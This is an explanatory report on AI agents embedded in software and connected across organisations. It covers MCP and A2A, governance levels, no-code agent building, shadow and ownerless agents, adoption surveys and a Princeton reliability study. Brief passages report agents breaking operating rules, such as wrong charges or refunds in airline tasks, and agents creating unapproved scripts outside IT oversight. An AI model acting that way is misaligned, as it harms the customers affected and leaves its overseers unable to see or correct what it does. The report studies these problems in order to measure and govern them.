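# Reliability and oversight of AI agents that are embedded in software and connected across organisations

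## What is an AI agent, and how do agents of different organisations become connected?

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. A large language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and produces text. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can look up a stock level, find it low, fill in an order, send it and check for a confirmation. Some organisations build their own agents, others buy them from specialist suppliers, and many find them in software they already use, such as an office suite or a customer-records system. An agent that comes as a feature of other software is called an embedded agent.

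When two organisations that trade with each other both have agents, one agent's output can become the other's input, sometimes without anyone reading it. This makes it harder to judge an agent's reliability, which is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it behaves, rather than how often it succeeds on average. Oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it and intervene. It also becomes harder, because an organisation has little oversight of another organisation's agent.

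### The agent loop

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the loop as three repeated steps: plan, act and observe. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, wrote the report with funding from the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Here, "plan" means that the model produces output that people would associate with planning if a person had written it, whether or not the underlying process resembles thought.

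An agent that monitors a retailer's stock of kettles might work in three rounds. In the first, the model writes a query for the inventory database and gets back the number of kettles left, which is 12. In the second, it requests last month's sales and gets 90. In the third, it writes a request to reorder. If the database had returned an error in the first round, the model could have tried a different query.

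The model in this example only produces text. A layer of software called the harness turns that text into an action on the database, then turns the outcome back into text for the model. The harness can also stop at set points and wait for a person's approval. Additional software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools and services, and often a memory.

The deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to use, sets the agent's permissions. A retailer, for example, might let its stock agent read inventory and sales records but not change prices, and request purchases but not pay for them. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and authorisation means ensuring that the agent acts only within a mandate its principal has given. The deployer and the principal are often the same, but an assistant in an office suite may act for one employee under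 permissions that the employer set.

The same agent design can run as many separate copies, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls instances. Each instance has its own user, history, tools and memory, so two instances of the same design may behave quite differently.

The loop separates an agent from a fixed workflow that calls a language model. Suppose a company's software receives an invoice, has a model extract the amount, and writes it into a ledger. A programmer chose those steps in advance, and the model cannot add one, skip one or go back. Reid and colleagues do not count such a system as an agent, however good the model is. Many products are close to this boundary. In some of the customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues describe, a router agent picks a specialist agent and passes it the whole query, and often only one agent is active at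 a time. Companies accept the loss of flexibility because they want tight control over public-facing systems.

Chan and colleagues distinguish agents from older software by their ability to adapt to instructions that leave a lot unsaid. This ability is most of their appeal, but it also means that the deployer cannot list in advance every step an agent will take, including which other agents it will deal with.

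### Designed links and unnoticed ones

For Reid and colleagues, a link is any channel through which one agent affects another. That takes in a good deal more than conversation.

In the simplest case, developers build a way for one agent to send a request directly to another and get a reply. Coding assistants do this within a single product, where a lead agent starts several worker agents and gives each a part of the job.

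A tool call can also connect two agents, when one agent calls what its software lists as a tool and another agent does the work behind it. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, build such connections deliberately. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they explain that their assistant's software generates a tool for each outside agent, and the model chooses among these as it would among any other tools. But a vendor could also put an agent behind a tool that used to run ordinary code. The customer, who designed the connection to the tool, may never notice that it now leads to an agent.

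Agents can be connected through shared files and calendars without sending each other messages. For example, one employee's assistant moves a meeting, and a colleague's assistant reads the calendar and rebooks a train. Reid and colleagues name documents, calendars and codebases as places where agents that act for different people in one organisation may encounter each other. Public web content can also connect agents of different organisations. If a supplier's agent writes a product page that a retailer's agent reads, the two agents are connected even though neither company intended it.

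Customers also use agents. OpenAI's Operator, an example given by Chan and colleagues, compares products and buys goods through a web browser, on pages that companies built for people. Reid and colleagues report that consumer agents such as OpenClaw, which pursue open-ended requests with a lot of freedom, have started to appear as "users" of companies' customer-facing services. If a service requires a login, its records by default attribute the agent's actions to the account holder. So a company's service agent may be dealing with another agent, even though its designers assumed it would deal with a person.

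Unnoticed links may well be more common than deliberate ones at present. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and as of mid-2026 they had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through an explicit protocol. They spoke to selected contacts rather than conducting a survey, and there are exceptions, such as Eon. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) lists others, including Huawei, whose phone assistant Celia hands tasks to agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with such assistants so that users can start a message or video call through them. The foundation hosts the A2A protocol and has an interest in promoting it, but these are deliberate connections between different companies' software.

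### What MCP and A2A standardise

Two open standards matter most for the designed links. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an AI application reaches tools and data. On the Model Context Protocol website, its developers compare it to a USB-C port, one socket that fits many devices. An Agentic AI Foundation explainer distinguishes three participants. The host is the application a person uses, the server provides tools and data, and the client is a connector inside the host that connects to one server. A server can offer tools (functions the model calls, such as a search), resources (documents or records to read) and prompts (reusable templates). If the retailer puts an MCP server in front of its inventory database, any agent that supports MCP and has permission can query the database without code written for that pairing.

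The 28 July 2026 version of MCP was still the latest on 3 September (Granados, 2026). It abolishes sessions, so each request is now independent and carries the protocol version, the client's identity and the client's capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the release post's example, the client's identity consists of an application's name and version number, which identifies the calling software but not the company or person using it.

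A separate mechanism handles access rights, and the release tightens it by requiring a client to check which authorisation server it is dealing with before it redeems a login code. The release also deprecates MCP's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overhaul as shifting critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

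As Eon's engineers put it, an MCP server returns rows and the caller decides how to interpret them. MCP also does not check whether the rows are right or specify what the agent should do next.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers the case in which the thing at the other end is itself an agent. In the A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), its developers call MCP the vertical layer, between an agent and its tools and databases, and A2A the horizontal one, between peers. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the standard to four objects:

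- An agent card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that gives an agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A task is a unit of work, with an identifier and a state.
- A message carries content between the two agents.
- An artifact is whatever the task produced.

The retailer's purchasing agent would fetch the supplier's card, send a message that opens a task, and follow the task from "submitted" through "working" to "completed", or to "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". The task can also pause while the supplier's agent waits for more information, a credential or a person's approval. An agent that receives such a request while working for another agent can pass it on to that agent.

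A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the purchasing agent cannot see its model, tools, memory or plan. This opacity is much of the reason for having the protocol. Eon's engineers adopted A2A because a customer might want to connect an agent whose source code Eon would never see.

An A2A message can hold free text or structured data, so two agents can follow the protocol fully and still pass the order as a sentence. If the two organisations want the order in fixed, named fields that software can check, they have to agree on those fields separately.

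Ghumare (2026) lists further gaps in the second part of the guide. A2A has no standard directory of agents. A skill on an agent's card consists of a name, tags and examples, with no agreed meaning, so matching a job to an agent still requires a model's judgement or a hand-built table. A separate protocol handles payment. When a request passes from A2A to MCP, each layer has its own monitoring.

The Agentic AI Foundation presents signed agent cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare more carefully says that a valid signature shows that nobody has tampered with the card since the key's holder signed it. Whether to do business with the organisation behind that key is a separate decision. A signed card also falls short of full agent identity, which is a persistent, checkable identifier that ties a running agent to an accountable principal.

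Eon found two more gaps in A2A during daily use. The protocol has no standard place to state who is asking, and it carries too little information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. The asker's identity matters because teams at one company can define "active customer" differently, so the right answer depends on who is asking. The same problem between agents of two organisations is called semantic divergence. Eon's engineers worked around the missing identity by writing it into the field that labels the conversation, but they acknowledge that this works because they own both ends of the connection.

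Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation rather than to the companies that wrote them. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to the foundation about a year later. The foundation operates under the Linux Foundation with backing from Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology firms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Google released A2A in April 2025 and, according to Ghumare, handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, followed on 12 March 2026, and the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August.

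The most recent A2A release in September was 1.0.1, which only corrects errors in the text, according to a Korean developers' forum post, PyTorchKR's *[A2A 알아보기 1편] A2A 프로토콜* (2026). The same post names the eight companies on the steering committee: AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports that the foundation had 305 member organisations by 22 October. These bodies govern the text of a standard but not the agents that use it.

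### Three levels of common governance

Two agents can therefore use the same protocol even if their owners have no rules in common. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three levels according to the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an insurer that runs its own claims-processing agents can set each agent's permissions and change the whole system on its own authority. It trusts the agents because it knows where they came from. The risks arise within the system it governs, such as errors that cascade from one agent to the next.

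Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, set either by agreement among themselves or by an intermediary such as a marketplace. Each organisation still governs only its own agents. Members rely on the shared rules to trust one another, but they face new risks from other members, whose incentives differ and whose agents are hard to inspect.

In an open environment, agents have no common authority, so it is sensible to distrust unknown agents by default and to contain and verify every interaction. Voluntary standards can still set minimum requirements. Each level also has the risks of the level before it.

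Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation moves from one level to another by choosing where to deploy agents. This is hard to reconcile with their report of consumer agents on customer-facing services. A shop that opened its service agent to human customers chose to deal with the public, but it may now also be dealing with unknown agents without having decided to.

### An order that passes through five agents

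In an invented example, a retailer's stock agent finds that kettles are running low and asks the retailer's purchasing agent to reorder 100. The purchasing agent buys them from the sales agent of a supplier abroad. The sales agent books transport with a carrier's freight agent, which files the import papers through a customs broker's agent. The order involves five agents from four organisations.

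These agents form a chain, in which each agent acts on the output of the one before. A handoff is a point where one agent passes information or a task to the next. This chain has four handoffs, three of which cross from one organisation to another. The supplier's sales agent is a counterparty agent to the retailer, meaning that it acts for another principal and the retailer does not govern it.

Suppose that the links between companies use A2A and that nobody has agreed to share anything extra.

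| Organisation | Its own agents | What it can see of the others | What stays out of its sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Stock agent, purchasing agent | The sales agent's card, the state of the order, the messages and confirmation it receives | How the sales agent handled the order; the freight booking; the customs papers |
| Supplier | Sales agent | The order as it arrived; the freight agent's card, the state of the booking and its replies | The stock count behind the order; the exchange between carrier and broker |
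| Carrier | Freight agent | The booking as it arrived; the broker's agent's card, the state of the filing and its replies | The retailer's order, except for what the supplier copied into the booking |
| Customs broker | Filing agent | The shipment details that the freight agent sent | The order, the stock count and the reason for either |

An organisation that keeps proper logs can inspect all the instructions, tool calls and intermediate results of its own agents. The retailer can compare the 100 kettles on the order with the 12 on the shelf. The broker can check that the papers agree with one another and with the booking, but it cannot tell whether anyone wanted 100 kettles.

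The level of governance also varies along the chain. The first handoff falls under singular governance because the retailer owns both agents. The retailer and the supplier may trade through a marketplace with common rules. If the sales agent picks a carrier it found on the open web, that booking may have no agreed rules, and the retailer may never learn of it. Even if every neighbouring pair had a contract, the retailer and the broker might still have none with each other, and neither may know that the other exists.

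A2A does not require the supplier to name its carrier or hand over its logs, though a contract could. If 1,000 kettles arrive, the retailer has a problem of attribution, because it must establish which agent caused the outcome and which principal that agent was acting for. Four companies hold the records needed to do this. Each of the three exchanges between them has its own task identifier, and the companies would have to link these into one trail themselves.

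## How easy is it to build an agent, and how far have agents spread?

Each of the four companies in the kettle order could get its agent without a software team. The retailer could switch one on in software it already pays for, the customs broker could rent one from a specialist supplier, and an employee at either company could describe one in plain English to a tool that builds it.

### What lowered the barrier

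Most of the difficulty in building an agent is in the model, and the companies that train models have already dealt with much of it. Reid and colleagues credit much recent progress to techniques such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The resulting model can already plan over several steps and use tools. Anyone with an account can send it text and pay per call.

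That leaves little for the builder to do. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that a working agent fits in a few dozen lines of code. Professional teams also rely on ready-made models. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. In 70% of the systems, the developers wrote instructions for an off-the-shelf model and left the model unchanged.

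Other tools require no code at all. According to Microsoft's *Create an agent in Copilot Chat*, business users with no technical background can describe an agent's purpose, and Agent Builder turns the description into detailed instructions. Reid and colleagues think the big office suites matter disproportionately because their suppliers put agents into everyday tools, which brings them to non-technical staff by default. But OpenAI's workspace agents, which employees build and share inside ChatGPT, were switched off at launch for Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled them.

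A company can also buy agents as a service. Reid and colleagues list Microsoft Copilot Studio, Amazon Bedrock Agents and OpenAI Presence, along with specialist suppliers of customer-service agents. These suppliers often send engineers to work inside the customer's organisation and fit the agent to its systems. The customer needs no expertise of its own but depends on the supplier.

Consumers can also run personal agents, such as Hermes and the open-source OpenClaw. An employee who wants to use an agent at work may first need approval from risk and compliance staff, but consumers can approve one themselves, whether or not they have thought about the risk. Reid and colleagues think consumers therefore avoid a check that slows companies down.

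### Building an agent without code

OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work* (2026) takes the reader through an agent that prepares a sales team for its meetings. The person building it does roughly the following:

1. They type a request. The agent should find the next weekday's customer meetings, pull recent notes from the team's SharePoint folders, search the web for company news, write a brief of two to three pages, save it and email a summary.
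2. They read the plan that the tool drafts and select "Build this agent". The tool chooses the apps and writes the instructions.
3. They connect accounts. Each user's own calendar and email serve for that user's runs, but SharePoint goes through a service account, a login that belongs to the team. The agent uses this login whoever starts it.
4. They try the agent on their own meetings and check that the file exists, the email has arrived and the links open.
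5. They select "Create", which publishes the agent, and schedule it for 4 p.m. every weekday.
6. They share it with colleagues, who can duplicate it if they have permission to build agents.

In a conventional software project, someone other than the programmer would usually read the code, and testers would try cases the programmer had not chosen. A security team might examine what the program can access, and a manager would approve the release. The six steps above don't require any of these people. OpenAI does suggest further tests, such as comparing a brief with one a person wrote for last week's meeting, but the builder decides whether to run them and what counts as a pass. Microsoft's *Build your first agent with Agent Builder* describes a similar process, in which the builder tests the agent on a "Try it" tab, publishes it by selecting "Create", and can then share it with the whole organisation.

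Agent-building tools have built-in controls. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, agents ask by default before they send, edit or delete anything in a connected app. Administrators decide who may build and publish agents. Builders can also limit what an agent can do in an app, for example by allowing emails to only one company's addresses.

These controls still leave much to the builder's judgement. For some apps, the builder can change "Always ask" to "Never ask", and may want to if the agent runs on a schedule, since there may be nobody available at 4 p.m. to approve the email. The limits on apps also restrict only what an agent can request. If a builder blocked searches for the word "confidential", another search could still return a confidential email.

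Sharing an agent can also share its access to files and accounts. Anyone who can run the sales agent can use its SharePoint actions through the team's login, perhaps on files their own login would not open. If the builder connected a personal account instead, colleagues may be able to read data and take actions as the builder. OpenAI warns about this risk and recommends service accounts with narrow access.

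### Unlisted, duplicate and ownerless agents

A home-made agent may leave no contract, invoice or installed program, which a company usually has for software it buys. Technology that staff use without the IT department's approval is called shadow IT, and Canale and Soulis argue that agents could make it grow much faster. An agent acts with its user's rights, so it can install packages, schedule scripts and start MCP servers, and nobody has approved those either. Some of the software it leaves behind calls a model itself and could create more.

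They put the argument into a simple model:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

Here X(t) is the number of unapproved tools and scripts in month t, and A(t) is the number of employees using unapproved agents. Each of those employees creates ρ new tools or scripts a month. A share δ of the existing items goes out of use each month, because the organisation finds and retires them or people abandon them. A share φ of the existing items is agentic, and each agentic item creates σ new items a month without human involvement.

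If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock eventually levels off. If σφ is larger, the stock grows exponentially, even if no more employees take up agents. Canale and Soulis illustrate this with ρ = 0.5 and values that imply σφ = 0.10. Retiring 5% of the stock a month then leaves it growing by at least 5% a month. Retiring 15% a month makes it level off at ten items per employee, ten times the level without agents.

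Canale and Soulis chose these numbers to show how the model behaves, and they know of no measurement of σ. The first parts of their argument have better support, since agents plainly make small tools easy to build and act with their users' access rights. Whether the leftovers reproduce at any meaningful rate is still a guess.

An organisation has to find an unlisted agent before it can retire it. This is difficult because an agent looks much like an ordinary script that installs software, since both exchange data with a remote server and run commands. Canale and Soulis tested detection on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents and a set of harmless programs, some of which behaved exactly like agents. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged all these look-alikes. Canale and Soulis's own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known model provider,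 flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. But it scans periodically, and a single scan caught an intermittently running agent only about a third of the time.

Approved agents can accumulate too. IBM, which sells software for managing agents, calls this agent sprawl and distinguishes it from the use of unauthorised tools. Marketing and finance may each build an agent for the same job because neither can see the other's. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that people who govern AI in companies have a similar worry about agents that duplicate existing functions and run without adequate monitoring. Copying an existing agent makes duplication even easier. If a colleague copies the sales agent, the two versions are separate, so someone has to make any later correction in both.

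An agent can also keep running after its creator leaves the organisation. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) calls such an agent ownerless. Administrators can now block it, delete it or assign it a new owner. If the agent uses its creator's personal login, it may fail when the IT department closes that login, and someone will then notice. An agent on a service account may run for months without anyone checking that its instructions still suit the business.

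Microsoft has reported more than 100,000 agents on its own internal system. *Agents turn employees into software producers* (Kotnala, 2026) puts the number at 500,000 in Microsoft's Digital division and 25,000 at the consultancy McKinsey. Kotnala, who runs a firm that builds agents for clients, cautions that vendors use "agent" for anything from a scheduled task to a model that runs in a loop by itself. Many of the 500,000 may therefore not be agents in the sense used here, but there are still too many for people to review one by one. Microsoft's administrators use a central registry to find those that are unused, duplicated or without an owner, according to *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026).

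Other companies have tried to stop employees from building new agents. Kotnala's impression is that most IT teams have restricted or halted agent building while they work out which agents they already have. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, warns that employees who can't use approved tools will probably turn to unapproved ones. If so, a ban would replace some approved agents with unapproved ones.

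### What the adoption surveys counted

Four company surveys give the impression that nearly every large organisation has agents and few govern them well. They appear in IDC's *The Agent Economy Is Scaling Faster Than It Can Be Metered* (2026), OutSystems' *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise* (2026), an article by Deloitte and the Gartner release. OutSystems sells a platform for building agents, and the other three sell research or advice about technology. All four gain if companies believe agents are widespread and need managing, but their figures may still be right.

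| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Enterprises worldwide, July 2026 | At least one company-funded "agent-enabled workflow" in production | 95%, with about 11 such workflows on average |
| OutSystems | About 1,900 IT leaders | Use of AI agents "in some capacity" | 96%; 12% have a central platform to manage sprawl |
| Deloitte | 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisation's AI programme | A mature governance model for agents | 21% have one; about 80% do not |
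| Gartner | Organisations, reported in April 2026 | Belief that they have the right governance for agents | 13% |

Both adoption figures can include companies that barely use agents. A company with 20,000 employees and one agent that sorts IT requests would count towards IDC's 95%. The term "agent-enabled workflow" is also loose, and could include fixed workflows that use a model at one step. OutSystems' "in some capacity" is even looser, and its answers are older. Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl* dates them to December 2025 and January 2026.

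The Deloitte and Gartner figures are based on people's views of their own organisation's governance, which may be too generous. In IDC's survey, about 62% of organisations rated their control of agent costs as "defined" or "optimizing", the upper grades, yet 67% had overspent their agent budget by more than 10% in the past year. If people judge governance in general as generously as they judge cost control, even Deloitte's 21% may be too high.

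National statistics offices find far less use of AI of any kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. It uses a US Census Bureau survey that covers all employers except farms and drew about 117,000 responses. The share was still between 17% and 20% in early May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Since agents are only one kind of AI, the share of firms that knowingly used them must have been lower.

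Much of the gap between 18% and 95% comes from who was asked. Most employers are small, while IDC and OutSystems surveyed enterprises and their IT leaders. But size doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts AI use at only 50% to 60% even among very large US firms in information, professional services and finance. People who agree to answer a survey about AI may come disproportionately from companies that use it. The Census Bureau's survey, on the other hand, could undercount AI use, because whoever fills in the form may not know what every department is doing. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it.

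Few official figures cover agents specifically. The UK's technology department (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, and its *AI Adoption Research* reports that 16% used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of businesses. The interviews are more than a year old, and DSIT acknowledges that asking the person in charge of technology will not reveal unsanctioned use. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% of businesses used AI, three times the share in 2024. Its nearest category to agents is "virtual agents or chat bots", which does not separate software that acts from software that only answers. The UK's Office for National Statistics reported in June 2026 that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models, but it also had no separate category for agents.

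### What usage records show

Usage records do not depend on what a manager knows or wants to report, but the most detailed ones so far come from companies that sell agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), by a team of OpenAI staff and university researchers, analyses the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Even so, among people active on ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days, fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with organisational accounts.

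That minority uses Codex so heavily that Codex produced 63.3% of all the output organisational users generated on the two products. So a company can produce most of its AI output with an agent while most of its staff have never used one. Almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, but Johnston and colleagues do not regard their own company as typical.

Public data on agents' tools point to the same concentration among programmers. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 tools that developers had published for agents through MCP. According to Canale and Soulis's account of the results, software development made up 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only reading or analysing it, rose from 27% to 65% of usage in little more than a year. This trend suggests that people are giving agents more power to act, although a download doesn't prove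 that an agent is running. Canale and Soulis also cite a study of 128,018 GitHub projects, which estimated that 22–29% of them use coding agents.

### Forecasts

Gartner predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Microsoft's internal count shows that a company can reach such numbers if it includes every small helper that an employee builds, so the forecast's accuracy may depend largely on what Gartner counts as an agent. IDC expects 2.5 billion active agents worldwide by 2030, nearly 80 times as many as in 2025.

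Gartner also predicts that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, a forecast that Canale and Soulis cite from Reuters. Both of Gartner's predictions could come true, since staff can build thousands of small agents while their employer abandons its large projects. None of these forecasts is evidence of how many agents exist now.

### How much connection exists between organisations

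The surveys suggest that agents are widespread. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that companies had several agents each but rarely designed them to coordinate and, outside coding, were not combining them into systems.

Public-facing agents were tightly limited. They did high-volume work with little discretion, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers from a handbook, and some had to refuse if they found no relevant source. Companies limited them because a mistake in front of a customer damages the company's reputation and, in sectors such as finance, may break regulations. Start-ups are more willing to take risks, but most of those Reid and colleagues knew of also supplied tightly limited agents.

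This evidence is thin, since Reid and colleagues thank only ten people for consultation on industry practice, but Pan and colleagues found something similar with a different method. Of the 67 deployed systems for which they had an answer, 92.5% mainly served people. The other five mainly served other software, and some of those may have fed ordinary programs rather than agents. They also found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. They collected these answers between April and November 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and they caution against reading them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

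The two accounts are compatible because the surveys counted agents, while Reid and colleagues looked for links between them. A company with IDC's average of 11 workflows could have 11 agents that each deliver their work to an employee. It would count towards the 95% even though none of its agents were connected to each other. For now, many agents exchange information only through an employee, who reads one agent's summary and types a request to another.

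A connection between organisations also needs an agent at both ends, so connections can stay rare while agents spread and then increase quickly. If buyers and sellers traded with each other at random and a tenth of each used agents for orders, only one order in a hundred would have agents on both sides. If both shares rose fivefold, to a half, the proportion of such orders would rise twenty-five-fold, to one in four. The real figures may differ because trade isn't random, and large companies that adopt early may deal mostly with each other.

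According to IDC's survey, 36% of organisations had agent-enabled workflows in supply chain and procurement in July 2026. These departments deal constantly with other companies, so agents from different organisations might interact there. The figure doesn't show whether those workflows interact with suppliers' agents or only with their web forms and staff.

Deliberate connections between different organisations' agents therefore seem rare at present, with exceptions such as Eon and the phone assistants in China. The number of accidental connections, through customer-service systems or public web pages, is much harder to estimate, because none of the surveys or usage records above counted them and the companies involved may not know they exist.

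## How reliable is a single deployed agent?

Developers usually report an agent's performance as an average success rate, the share of a set of test tasks that it completes. A company that deploys the agent also needs to know whether it will handle the same request the same way each time, whether rewording a request makes it fail, whether anyone can predict which tasks it will get wrong, and how much damage its mistakes do.

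### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a retailer tests two customer-service agents on five requests: a refund, a change of address, a delivery query, a cancellation and an exchange. The steady agent always gets the exchange wrong and everything else right. The erratic agent gets each request right 80% of the time. Both have an average success rate of 80%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tell such agents apart with a measure they call outcome consistency:

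C = (1/T) · Σ (2p − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, p is the share of successful attempts at a given task, and the sum runs over all the tasks. The squared term is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent scores 1 on every request, including the exchange, so its consistency is 1. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on every request, so its consistency is 0.36.

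A related measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all k attempts. Many benchmarks instead report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | about 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | above 0.99 |

The retailer would probably prefer the steady agent, since employees could handle exchanges and the agent could handle everything else. No such rule would help with the erratic agent, because it might get any request wrong. Yet a benchmark that reported pass@5 would make the erratic agent look nearly perfect.

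### Twelve measures in four groups

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as several properties rather than one. They found four that recur across these industries. Consistency is repeatable behaviour under the same conditions, and robustness is stable performance when conditions change. Predictability means that an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety, which they define narrowly, is about how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how serious the results are. The study does not cover deliberate attacks on agents.

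| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | How similar the kinds of action are from run to run |
| | Action order | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, relative to normal |
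| | Environment | Success rate when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal |
| | Prompts | Success rate with reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
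| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A coding agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because confidence that is the same for every answer is useless for deciding which ones to check.

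The overall reliability score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare, serious failures. For example, Princeton University's figures show that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of customer-service tasks. Its violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The safety score is one minus the product of those two numbers, or 0.96. Despite that high score, a company might be concerned if its agent mishandled one booking in sixteen.

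Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not think this definition transfers directly to agents yet, because an agent can reach the right result by an unacceptable route, and nobody can list all the requests, websites and tools it will encounter. They therefore offer their measures as a working approximation.

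Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more confident that the established methods still apply, provided that any claim of reliability comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They also warn that the evidence may stop being valid whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow change. This is a problem for companies that use embedded agents, because their old test results no longer describe the product once the supplier replaces the underlying model.

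### How the Princeton study tested agents

The study first appeared in February 2026. Its final version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026.

Each model ran as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative. It talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's policies and changes bookings. A program then checks whether the database is correct at the end. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

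Every agent attempted every task five times. Where a model had a setting for randomness, the researchers turned it to zero, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware and the load on the provider's servers. They then changed the conditions:

- An older model, GPT-4o, reworded each task five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
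- Software made tool calls fail at random, with timeouts, server errors and similar faults, at a nominal rate of 20%.
- Other software renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times.
- After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own answer from 0 to 100.
- GPT-4o read the records of each run and judged whether the agent had broken any rules, and how badly.

The fault test may have been milder than a 20% fault rate would be without retries. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before passing the fault to the agent. The retries have success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so an agent would see a lasting fault in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

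### Small gains over two years

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, and barely visible on GAIA, which includes open-ended web research. They suggest that customer-service tasks are easier to do consistently because only a few actions make sense at each point, whereas open-ended research can go wrong in many more ways.

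Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, and recent models from all three companies broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Most agents also handled faults and changed data formats well, although this result means less if the fault test was mild. Rewording the instructions caused more problems, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently can end up running a different search.

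Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and don't always use the same one.

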